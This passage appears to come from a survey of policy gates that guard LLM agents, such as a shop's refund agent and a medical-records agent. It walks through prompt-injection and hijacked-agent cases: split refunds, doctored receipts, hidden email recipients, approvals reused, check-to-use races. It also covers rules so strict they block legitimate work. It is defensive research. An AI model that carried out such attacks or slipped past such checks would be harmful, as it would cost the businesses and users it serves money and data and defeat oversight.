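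The steps can also belong to different agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that keeps its advisers and traders apart because advisers learn about deals before the public does. An advisory agent reads the data on a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Each agent stayed within its own permissions, so a gate that examined them separately would find no violation.

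A gate that reads only the current request and the current database has to either allow the email to the supplier or forbid all such emails, because the harmful email and the ordinary one can have the same φ, especially if the agent has reworded the data. The two emails differ in an earlier event, so a new fact about that event would help, and the gate can collect it as the agent works.

### Small harms that add up

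Suppose an attacker and some accomplices have placed 40 orders at the shop, each for a working $180 blender. A compromised model proposes a full refund on each order. No refund exceeds the price of its order, every payment goes to the original card, and each amount is below the $200 threshold for staff approval. Without a daily limit, the gate allows all 40 refunds, and the shop loses 40 × $180 = $7,200.

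Now suppose the policy caps unapproved refunds at $1,000 a day. Five refunds come to $900, and a sixth would bring the total to $1,080, so the gate sends it to staff. The same 40 refunds therefore take eight days. Over *D* days, the unapproved loss is at most $1,000 × *D*, however many orders the attacker has. If staff notice after two days, the shop has lost $1,800 on the blenders. If they take eight days to notice, all 40 refunds will have gone through, just later than they would have without the cap.

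The cap has two further weaknesses. If the count restarts at midnight, an attacker can get up to $2,000 in refunds within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after. Counting the previous 24 hours' refunds before approving each new one prevents this. Because the cap applies no matter who asks, an attacker can also use it up early each day, and every honest customer then has to wait for staff.

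Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate the problem for a company with many agents. Fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of total exposure in a trading day. When a price alert makes buying attractive to all of them at once, each purchase passes its own check, but total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents, exposure stayed within the limit, and with a thousand it was 48 times the limit. The alert in the simulation is genuine, but a planted one could have the same effect.

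Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared account that the system charges before each purchase goes ahead. The charge is the part of the money that the company could lose for good. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, so the expected loss is 25%. To be cautious, the system charges 52%, which the loss will exceed only one time in 20. The account is therefore full after about

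$250,000 / 0.52 ≈ $481,000

of purchases, and the expected loss on these is a quarter of that, about $120,000, or 0.48 times the limit. The simulated losses stayed close to 0.48 for every number of agents.

The shared account also limits an attacker who splits one large payment into small ones. When the attacker split a $1.5 million transfer, the individual checks let it all through, but the shared account admitted only $459,000, however small the pieces. A safety switch stopped all the agents when *observed* losses reached a limit, but when reports of losses arrived late, actual losses reached 2.2 times that limit because the money had already gone.

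The account limits total charges, not actual losses. If the system misprices a type of purchase, or one event makes many purchases go bad together, losses can exceed the limit while the account stays in balance. The account also stops useful work, and in the simulation only 14% of the purchases prompted by the alert went through.

Harm can accumulate without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. If nothing limits the total, a program that retries a failed request at a few cents a time can run up a bill of thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Such incidents recur across independent projects, but Khan searched for them specifically, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

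### Rules that read the history

A running total is the simplest history-dependent rule. Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for rules of this kind. For each policy *j*, they define a function

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, with details such as its registered purpose and owner. *Pᵢ* is the path, the record of the agent's first *i* steps with their inputs and outputs. *s*\* is the step the agent proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the company's agents. (*Pᵢ* and *s*\* are unrelated to the permitted set *P*(*s*) and the state *s*.) The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. It is deterministic, so an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce any decision.

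Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and returns only 0 or 1. Because it doesn't use the path, the content of the request or the shared record, it can't express a rule such as "no email to outsiders after reading confidential data".

For that rule, Kaptein and colleagues give every data source a sensitivity level. If the proposed step would send data outside the company, the function returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the highest level that exists. An agent that has read level-3 data on a scale of 4 scores 0.75 when it tries to email a supplier. An agent that has read nothing sensitive scores 0 for the same email. When several policies apply, the system combines their scores:

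*v* = 1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*)

If a second policy, on task length, returns 0.2 for the same email, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The company sets thresholds on *v* that determine whether the step goes ahead, waits (for example, for human approval) or ends the task.

For most rules, the gate can check a few stored values instead of rereading the whole path at each step. These values, which the system updates after every step, include the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has approved an external action, and the number of steps. Rules about several agents also require the shared record, which holds the sensitivity of the data in each active task, which side of an information barrier each agent has touched, and who delegated work to whom. With that record, the gate can stop the advisory agent from dealing with the trading side after that agent has read about the deal.

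The gate's records determine which attacks it can distinguish from honest work. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Alice approves a reply, and the gate records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction can then make the agent use that approval to send her private data, so her own reply never goes out. If the gate instead records the exact text and recipient, the agent can send only the message she approved. A rule in *Tether* requires a longer history, because it forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive source and hasn't rewritten since. The rule is precise when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but approximate when the agent has only a command line, because each event in the history is then just a line of text.

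A history rule also has to take effect early enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares three plans in which an agent reads an outsider's email and a secret, and gives up its ability to send messages. If the agent gives up the ability after reading both, an injected instruction can make it send the secret first. If it does so after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected instruction can still make it send private data left over from an earlier session. Only the third plan, in which the agent gives up the ability before reading the email, is safe, but it doesn't work for an agent that has to answer the email.

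Kaptein and colleagues present a framework but no experiments. Two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that makes such an engine. The engine's scores rank concerns by seriousness, but nobody has yet checked them against actual violations, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. The framework also assumes that agents don't plan around the rules, for instance by keeping every step just under a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current agents when nobody is attacking, but call it fragile. It fails against an adaptive attacker who controls the model and knows the thresholds.

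Tiffany and colleagues measured how much a policy check gains from taking earlier calls into account. In *Sapien*, a language model writes a policy for the task as a pattern of permitted call sequences. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who appears in last week's list, and only the amount shown there. A fixed limit on the arguments couldn't express this, because the recipient isn't known until the agent reads the list. The policy engine stores the agent's position in the pattern and the results of earlier calls. If the calls so far fit the pattern in two ways, it keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

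They then assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves each attack. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools written for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Stopped by a tool list | Stopped by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32% | 65% |

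Toolathlon consists of longer tasks with more than 600 tools between them. Both defences do worse there because the attack goals use the task's own tools, as an attacker who had studied the policy would do. AgentDojo instead pairs each task with goals written for the whole environment, and these often need a tool that the task doesn't use. The Toolathlon figures are therefore probably closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve, although the researchers wrote the Toolathlon goals themselves.

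Of the attacks that Sapien didn't stop, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, which no fixed rule could check. Usually the harm was in what the agent wrote. In the other cases, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document that an attacker could edit. Sapien can use a language model to check whether, say, an email is a faithful summary, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker could fool every such check. The other successful attacks on Toolathlon all got through because of loose rules, such as one that named the right folder but not the right file. A tighter policy would stop those attacks but not the false interview summary, because a hijacked agent can read the same feedback and write to the same file, in the same order, as an uncompromised one.

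## Can an attacker deceive the gate itself?

An attacker who can't persuade a gate may still be able to feed it a false fact. A fixed rule applies the same test every time, but it gives the wrong verdict if a value it reads is wrong. Suppose a customer used a voucher to buy a $150 mixer and paid only $60. The mixer breaks, and the customer emails the shop to ask for $150 back, attaching a doctored receipt for that amount. The shop's rule is

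refund ≤ amount paid

If the proposer fills in the amount paid from the receipt, the gate compares 150 with 150 and allows the refund. If the gate reads the payment record, it compares 150 with 60 and denies it. The email contained no instruction to the model, and the model read the receipt correctly, so in the first case the shop would have lost the same $90 even with a model that resisted every prompt injection.

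The designer also has to choose the right record. Customers can't edit the shop's order record, which lists the mixer at $150, but a gate that used that price would overpay too.

### Where the gate gets its facts

When a request arrives as ordinary prose, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends letting the model extract an amount from an email, for example, but having the gate check it against the balance in the company's own records. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that works out every fact the policy needs from a snapshot of the authoritative records, taken before each decision. A planted note claiming that the customer has already approved a change has no effect, because the gate looks for the approval in those records.

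The designer has to decide field by field who could have written each value, because an attacker may have written some of the values in the shop's own database. That database holds the amount paid, which only the payment software can write, next to a comments field that holds whatever the customer typed. *Agenra* makes the same distinction between a trusted search tool, which can return text that an attacker wrote, and a particular directory field that the company relies on for addresses.

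Some values can't come from a fixed record because they depend on the task. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) requires any tool-call argument that carries authority, such as a recipient, to match the task's permissions or appear in the user's request. If the value appears only in a planted document, the system blocks the call. The body of a message may still come from documents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* similarly never lets text in a tool result establish consent.

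### Deciding again without the outsiders' text

Companies have begun to use *typed decision models* for judgements that no field in a record can settle, such as whether a complaint is urgent. These models return only a probability, an option from a list or a score. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) cites a study of one such model, Jev, from the company TypeSafe. In that study, planted instructions steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target.

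Wang and colleagues found that argument works much better. They added comments, labelled as external, that argued for another reading of the facts or the question without giving instructions or introducing new facts. These comments changed 75 of the 216 decisions that Jev had got right (34.7%). On five other models, they changed between 47% and 67%.

Their defence, the Provenance Gate, isn't a gate in the sense used so far, because a model still makes the decision. The procedure around the model is fixed, however. The application labels every entry in a case by its source. The case record and certain sources, such as a designated reviewer, are authorised to supply or change facts, and everyone else can only comment. The procedure then works as follows:

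1. The application removes all the unauthorised entries.
2. The model answers the question from the record and the authorised entries alone. This is the trusted decision.
3. In the same query, the model says whether any authorised entry changes the rule for deciding, as opposed to the facts.
4. If the authorised entries have changed the decision, the change takes effect only if the model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that they left the rule alone. Otherwise a person decides. A person also decides if the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two options.
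5. In all other cases, the application uses the trusted decision, whatever the outside comments say.

In the shop, a warehouse report that the mixer's motor has burnt out would be an authorised change of fact, but the same statement in the customer's email would be an assertion that could affect the decision only after the warehouse confirmed it. The procedure doesn't involve judging whether the customer is honest or persuasive. The final decision doesn't take the outside comments as input, so their wording can't change it, just as explanations can't change the verdict of a gate that never receives them.

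When Wang and colleagues replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, the Provenance Gate blocked all of them. Four defences that relied on instructions or markings in the prompt blocked between 41% and 57%. When the attack could adapt to each of these four defences, its successes fell by only 24% to 38%.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the replayed cases had no authorised entries. The procedure therefore returned the decision Jev had made before the comments arrived, and the researchers had attacked only decisions that were right at that point. A separate test on 18 records is stronger evidence because each record also had a genuine, authorised change of fact. Jev alone followed 11.9% of the unauthorised variants. With the Provenance Gate, it followed none, and every authorised change took effect.

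The number of escalations depends on the model. Of the 75 replayed attacks, only one went to a person. With the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters), the procedure held up 45.5% of the authorised changes because the model misclassified them as changes to the rule. With another small model it held up 6.2%, and with the remaining four it held up none. A weak model therefore creates more work for staff but doesn't let attacks through. A simpler defence, which sends every low-confidence answer to a person, blocked 64% of the replayed attacks and escalated about a quarter of the decisions that Jev had got right when there were no comments.

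A customer who points out a real mistake is also ignored until an authorised person confirms it, so the shop would need staff to read complaints. The procedure protects the model's decision but doesn't improve it. In the test with authorised changes, final accuracy ranged from 70% to 97% across the six models.

### Documents as evidence

Companies often require documents, such as an approved change request or a test report, before an action can go ahead. An agent that collects these documents may pick up an old one or one that an attacker wrote. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate that checks the documents as well as the action. The gate can deny the action, allow it or send it to a person for review. When rules conflict, denying the action takes precedence over review, and review takes precedence over allowing it.

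Their threat model assumes that the gate, its policy and its keys are safe. The attacker can manipulate the proposed action, the destination, the context, the documents and the version of the policy that the request names. The gate has a check for each way of abusing the documents:

| Weakness in the evidence | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Stale | Rejects a document that is no longer current |
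| Forged | Checks the signature and the quality of the source |
| Contradictory | Looks for documents that conflict and sends the case to a person |
| Low authority | Gives little weight to official-sounding text in a weak source |
| Excessive in volume | Ignores the number of documents and looks for the required types |

The last check works because each rule lists the types of document it needs. For the set *T* of required types, the evidence is sufficient only if

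for every type in *T*, at least one document of that type passes the checks

If a production change needs an approved ticket, ten meeting notes can't replace it. However, the contradiction check works only if the gate has both documents. An agent that chose the evidence could leave out the document that doesn't support its request, so the gate should fetch documents from the company's systems itself.

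Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the gate on 60,000 simulated cases, which included forged, stale, contradictory and low-authority evidence. The gate allowed no action it should have stopped. When they removed the evidence check, 57% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.7% when they removed only the search for contradictions. Most of the protection therefore came from requiring acceptable documents.

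The zero is partly due to the test itself, because the simulated cases define a correct answer by the same evidence rules that the gate enforces. The design also has a weakness, because the formula that scores each document was fitted to synthetic examples and the document's writer controls two of its inputs, the document's substance and its references to policy. The attacks did not include a search for wording that raises the score. A signature that the gate verifies with a key is much harder to imitate than a writing style.

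In a smaller test, two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian rules and agreed on all of them: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. The gate wrongly allowed none, but it unnecessarily sent 30 of the 80 allowable actions to a person. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report a false-review rate of 20% because they divide by all 150 cases, but the rate among allowable actions is 37.5%. Gemma 4 31B, a language model tested on the same cases, sent only one of the 80 to review and also wrongly allowed none. This comparison measures agreement with human judges, not how well the language model would handle evidence written to deceive it.

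### When the trusted source is wrong

Provenance shows where a value came from, but not whether it is true. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to add a software package to a project. The package's name has to come from a public catalogue, and the attacker is a lawful publisher there. Every provenance label is correct, so the check passes.

The problem also arises without a hostile publisher. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* points out that if a tool returns a list of records, provenance can't show which one the user meant, because they all have the same source. If the shop's agent looks up a customer's five orders and picks the wrong one to cancel, the order number is still genuine.

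Taint tracking can at least stop a false value from gaining trust as it moves through the system. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), raising a value's trust level requires an explicit certificate that applies to only one kind of argument. But the tracking software has to observe each step. *Kairos* places its gate at the edge of the agent's environment, where it can't follow a value that a hostile agent has encoded. Its provenance rules therefore assume an agent that obeys planted instructions but doesn't disguise data. If the agent does disguise data, only the limits on what may leave the environment still hold.

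### One action, two readings

Even when the gate is given true facts, it may approve one action while the executor carries out another. This happened in the earlier case, where the gate read an amount in cents and the payment software read it in dollars.

The usual remedy is to convert every argument to one standard form before the check, in this case an amount with its unit. *Faramesh* (2026) gives reasons for this that are unrelated to attackers. A language model writes the same request differently from one run to the next, and two tools may use different names for the same operation. A deterministic gate is guaranteed to return the same verdict only for identical inputs, so without a standard form the verdict could depend on how the model phrases the request.

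Conversion helps only if the executor receives the converted version. If the gate checks the converted amount but passes on the original text, the payment software can still misread it.

This problem is severe for command lines because the checker has to interpret a whole language. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested eight coding agents in general use and found that every checker allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, accepts a strict subset of the command language and turns each command into a structured plan. It compares every program's arguments with a list of permitted uses, then runs the approved plan directly, so nothing interprets the original text again. The operating system's sandbox stays on.

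ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases, most of which Li generated from templates, grammar rules and mutations. In a test with ten models acting as agents, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with ShellPlan. The check took about a millisecond per task.

The strict subset makes some ordinary work harder. Across the ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 legitimate tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without a defence. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed 56 of 60 tasks, while the four smaller ones completed only 18 of 40. Weak models often can't rewrite a rejected command in the permitted style, which strong models can usually do.

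### Why a weak check can pass its tests

Besides counting how many of their 33 attack variants each gate would admit, Aljumaily and colleagues ran the gates against simulated attackers in their 13-task workplace:

| Gate | Variants admitted, of 33 | Success of one fixed attempt | Success within 25 varied attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | 27 | 53% | 85% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 15% | 85% |
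| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 15% | 31% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 4% | 8% |

The fixed attack uses ordinary forms for its arguments. If it asks the agent to email a stranger, for example, the stranger's address appears plainly in the recipient field, and both argument checks detect that it isn't approved. The hardened check differs from the naive one only in how it handles unusual forms, so the fixed attack can't reveal the difference. Tests with real models didn't reveal it either. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% of attacks got past the naive check and 9% got past the hardened one. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 21% and 22%.

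The varied attacker tries up to three forms of an argument in each attempt. Against this attacker, the naive check was no better than the plain tool list, although it blocks a third of the known variants and admits nine fewer than the list does. The attacker needs only one working form per task, and in 11 of the 13 tasks the naive check admitted at least one.

A company's own tests should therefore vary the arguments too.

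### Changes between the check and the action

Facts that were true when the gate read them can also change before the executor acts. Suppose the payment record shows that $60 is still refundable on the mixer, and the gate allows a $60 refund. Before the executor sends the money, a staff member refunds the same order by hand. The executor then pays as well, and the customer gets $120.

Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it in AI agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks. It combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes in the data, and tools that merge the check with the use, which together cut the rate of such flaws in the agents' actions from 12% to 8%.

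A company has better options for records that it controls. It can make the check and the payment a single database transaction, so that nothing else can alter the order in between. Or it can give every state of the record a revision number, as *LEANGUARD* does, and have the executor act only if

revision at execution = revision at check

If the revision numbers differ, the gate has to decide again. In the mixer example, the manual refund would change the revision number, and the new check would find nothing left to refund.

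*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a browser. These agents cannot lock a web page that belongs to someone else, so the page may change after the agent chooses what to click and before the click happens. A gate that approves the click therefore approves little more than a position on the screen. Examining the outgoing request instead lets the gate check the payee and amount the browser is about to submit, even if the page has changed.

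Checking at the point of execution also covers routes that bypass the gate. A gate inside the agent's software checks only the calls that pass through that software. If the payment service itself refuses any request without a current approval, it also blocks unapproved requests from a forgotten script or a second tool. The O'Reilly article suggests issuing the password for a dangerous action only for the moment the gate permits it, so there is no standing password to steal. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a service that also compares each permission with a live record on the server, so an attacker who stole the key that signs permissions still couldn't create a valid one.

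*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public test of a gate that intercepts each tool call just before it runs, adding about 53 milliseconds. Participants competed for a $5,000 prize. Under a permissive policy, they manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group made 879 attempts and found no false value or bypass that worked. If those attempts were a fair sample, the true success rate would be at most about 0.3%. However, the test compares two policies, and a restrictive policy can also block attacks by permitting very little.

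### Approval of one exact action

A member of staff must approve large refunds, which creates another gap between check and execution. As with the reply that Alice approved, if the approval is recorded too loosely, a compromised model can use it for a different amount or card. European payment rules have addressed this problem for years by tying the code that a payer enters to the amount and payee shown on the screen, so that the code stops working if either changes.

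Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the idea to agents. Their gateway, which runs on a computer that the agent can't reach, converts the proposed call to a standard description of its effect, Δ. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the description changes:

*h* = H(Δ)

The user's phone signs *h*, and the gateway executes the stored description without asking the agent for the details again. The agent's explanation is not part of Δ. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 AgentDojo attack cases, this design stopped every attempt to swap the action, reuse an approval or extend it to cover something else, while an approval that named only the session allowed all of them.

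The approver must also see what the signature covers. In one example, the user wants a report sent to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden recipient. Kodathala and colleagues showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused when the gateway wrote the description from the actual call. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the gateway's.

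The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study involved no human approvers, who may read less carefully than the models did. Signing on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, though it should matter if an attacker takes over that computer.

An approval should work only once, but rejecting reused tokens isn't enough to ensure this. If the payment company's reply gets lost, the system may issue a new token for the same approval, and the shop pays twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore identifies an approved action by the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target, and keeps the same record however many tokens exist. Each confirmation also has a permanent identifier, which distinguishes a retry from a second,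 identical refund that staff also approved.

*LEANGUARD* ties a confirmation to the revision number of the records as well as to the exact proposal, which covers a case the digest alone would miss. Suppose staff approve a $450 refund on a coffee machine, and a colleague refunds $100 of it before the payment goes out. The approved action hasn't changed, but it would now overpay by $100. Because the colleague's refund changed the revision number, the approval lapses and staff have to review the refund again.

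### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a gate can't reach a verdict because the payment records are offline, the tool is unfamiliar or an argument won't convert to the standard form. A gate that *fails open* then lets the action through, and one that *fails closed* stops it.

A gate that fails open spares customers a wait when a fault occurs, but an attacker can exploit even rare faults. Suppose one records lookup in 200 fails. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one unchecked refund, with no limit on its amount. The attacker may also be able to cause the fault. The threat model of *AID-Guard* includes an attacker who crashes processes, makes responses disappear and sends competing requests at the same moment, so its gate refuses the action if it loses access to the record of current permissions.

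A gate can also fail open by falling back on a weaker check. When the basic version of the system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* can't determine where a call will send data, it checks only where the value came from, and the design's guarantee no longer holds. The hardened version blocks the call, along with any call to an unknown tool. A third version asks a person about destinations it can't determine.

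VeriWeave likewise sends an action to a person when no rule covers it. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed this default, the share of all simulated cases that the gate wrongly allowed rose from zero to 12.8%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from zero to 14.3%.

When a reply is lost, the action may already have happened, so failing closed means assuming that it did. *Agenra* counts an attempt against the agent's quota even if the outcome is unknown, and *LEANGUARD* records a reservation before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time operation while the result is in doubt. ToolGate in effect fails open when a confirmation is empty, because it leaves the refund off the record.

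If the gate fails closed, an attacker who can take the payment records offline can stop all refunds. For the shop, this means annoyed customers and some extra work for staff. For an agent that controls industrial equipment, refusing a command may be dangerous, for example when the command would open a relief valve. The designer of such a gate has to choose a safe state for the equipment in advance and make sure the equipment can reach that state without the agent.

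## What happens when the rules are incomplete or too strict?

A policy can permit a harmful action because nobody wrote a rule against it, or deny a legitimate action because a rule covers too much. Suppose the online shop leaves out its third rule, which requires refunds to go to the card used for the purchase. A compromised model can then send refunds to the attacker's card. If the shop keeps the rule but allows no exceptions, a customer whose card has expired can't get a refund.

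The customer with the expired card will complain, and staff can soon work out which rule caused the problem. An attacker who finds a gap in the rules will exploit it quietly. Staff therefore hear far more about strict rules than about missing ones, and most requests to change the policy are to loosen it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) warn in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protection off entirely.

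Loosening a rule can make it allow actions it should block. Suppose the shop allows refunds to a different card whenever the original has expired, and the proposer fills in whether it has. A compromised proposer can then claim that every card has expired. The shop should check the expiry with the payment company, or have a member of staff review such refunds.

If the policy check denies any action its rules don't cover, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, a forgotten permission causes it to block a legitimate action. If the check instead allows such actions, an attacker can exploit a forgotten prohibition.

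### Harm as rules go missing

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated incomplete policies by keeping each rule of their task-bound gate with a fixed probability. They ran the gate against the compromised model and again scored harm from 0 to 10.

| Chance that each rule is present | Mean harm with the gate alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 |
| 20% | 7.60 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 80% | 1.62 |
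| 100% | 0.69 |

At 80% coverage, with a fifth of the rules missing, mean harm rises only about a tenth of the way from 0.69 with all the rules to 10 with none. One possible reason is that some attacks break several rules, so one rule still stops them when another is missing. Simulated human review lowered harm when coverage was partial but left it at 10 when there were no rules.

The 1.62 shouldn't reassure a company much, because the simulation drops rules at random and averages the results, whereas a company has one policy with particular gaps. That average could come from many harmless gaps and a few disastrous ones. Without its card rule, the shop still has three rules out of four, or 75% coverage, but it has lost the rule that stops attackers from collecting the money. People also tend to miss rules for situations nobody imagined, rather than random ones, and an attacker will look for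 those situations.

### Who writes the rules?

The head of customer service knows when a refund is legitimate but probably can't write rules in Cedar or Rego, and a programmer who can may not know the refund rules. Translating the rules into code by hand is also slow. Mondl and colleagues start from work by Hong and colleagues, who prepared a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records and then hand-coded checks for 23 of them.

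Mondl and colleagues use language models to do the translation:

1. An ordinary program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the possible actions and the type of each field.
2. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written policy, and drafts a set of Cedar rules.
3. Cedar's own software checks the draft. It looks for syntax errors, fields that aren't in the schema, rules that can never have any effect and rules that contradict each other. Gemini gets the error messages and up to three more tries.
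4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a list of criteria.
5. The first model revises the rules in response to both checks. The finished policy goes to an engine outside the agent, which blocks the agent's actions if the engine itself fails.

From then on, no language model takes part in the decisions. But only step 4 checks whether a rule matches what the hospital meant. That step relies on a model from the same family as the one that wrote the rule, and both may misread a sentence in the same way.

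### A test of coverage

Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use medical records. They replayed recorded runs through the Cedar engine and counted the runs in which it would have denied at least one action. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints into Cedar from the code of Hong and colleagues' software, to match that software's checks.

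The recordings covered three versions of the agent's tools. Depending on the version, the engine blocked 30% to 58% of runs on 300 ordinary tasks and 72% to 86% on about 50 tasks designed to manipulate the agent. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the written policy than the hand-coded checks do, though they don't say how many of the 88 rules they cover. They write that the engine consistently blocked a larger share of runs than Hong and colleagues found unsafe, but by their own figures this was true in four of the six comparisons. The block rate was lower when the agent used raw web requests, at 30% against 39% on the ordinary tasks.

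Across the three versions, the agent tried to write to a record in a total of 99 runs on the manipulative tasks and 259 on the ordinary ones. The engine blocked all 99 of the former and 253 of the latter. A gate that denied every write would have blocked 100% of both, so the result doesn't show that the rules can tell an attack from a doctor's normal request. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not how much work the agent could still do, so nobody knows how many of the 253 were false blocks.

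Many of these denials might have added only one step. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. A live agent could have responded to the denial by asking the user, but a recorded run can't change. Other rules stopped agents that were only reading. In one version of the tools, the engine blocked 94 of the 216 ordinary runs that contained no writes.

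Mondl and colleagues work for Sondera, which makes the software that enforces these policies. But they published the full rules, so anyone can check them.

### Where a misreading gets in

Cedar by default denies any action that no rule permits. The published policy reverses this by starting with a rule that permits everything and then forbidding particular actions. So if the translation skipped an instruction, or Cedar can't express it, any action that instruction would have forbidden stays permitted. Four of the written policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they cover matters, such as clinical reasoning, that require a judgement about text.

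A flexible instruction can also become rigid when it is translated into a formal rule. The written policy tells the agent to stop after a tool error, report the failure and suggest safe next steps. The Cedar version, which was triggered 346 times, denies every tool call, including a corrected attempt, if the last result was an error.

Some rules depend on facts that the surrounding software extracts by matching simple word patterns. One rule lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for urgency, and the software checks this by searching the user's messages for words such as "urgent" or "rush". A user who writes "this is not urgent" would probably pass the check.

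Two reasonable-looking rules can also combine to stop an agent from stating an order's correct priority. Besides the urgency rule, the policy has a rule, copied from Hong and colleagues' software, that any order stating a priority must have the highest one, "stat". If an agent marks a routine order as routine, this rule denies it, and if the agent marks it as "stat", the urgency rule does. The order gets past both rules only if the agent leaves the priority out. Cedar's software can find rules that contradict each other outright, but these two don't, since a "stat" order that the user asked for satisfies both. The rule requiring "stat" fired 280 times in the replay.

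A nurse who received these instructions would notice the problem and ask somebody. The engine applies them every time until someone edits the policy.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four errors that models make when writing Rego and that the language's own checks don't detect:

- The model turns "may not" into a default refusal without an explicit denial, so another rule can still allow the action.
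- It drops a condition such as "for their own team".
- It turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.
- It leaves out the default refusal, so an unmatched request gets no answer, which some software treats as permission.

Three of the four can allow too much without anyone seeing an error message. Even the missing denial looks fine until someone adds a broader permission.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared a single prompt with a tool that first splits each sentence into parts such as the person, the action and the condition. Both used Claude on 372 written requirements. The single prompt produced a policy that passed every check for 15.3% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% for the tool. Most of the difference came from requirements for which the single prompt produced no policy. On the 77 requirements for which both produced a policy, 74% of the single prompt's policies passed, compared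 with 91% of the tool's. The single prompt left out the ownership condition in three of the five cases that needed it, while the tool included it in all five, but five cases are too few for a reliable rate. The tool also derives its tests from the model's interpretation of the sentence, so a misinterpretation can produce both a wrong rule and a test that the rule passes.

The main difficulty with machine-written policies is now getting the permissions right rather than the syntax. *Reparo* (2026) reports that 99–100% of these policies are valid after the model repairs them using error messages, but it measures separately whether they make the right decisions. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) finds that even the strongest models often write policies that don't match the intended permissions.

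One remedy is to translate each finished rule back into ordinary language and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LMMs* (2026) tests this with a language model doing the comparison. The model found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted, including 109 of 120 rules that named too broad a resource, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. That makes it a useful filter, but an attacker needs only one of the errors it misses, so someone who knows the business should still read the rules that protect money or patients.

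### Can an attacker influence the rules?

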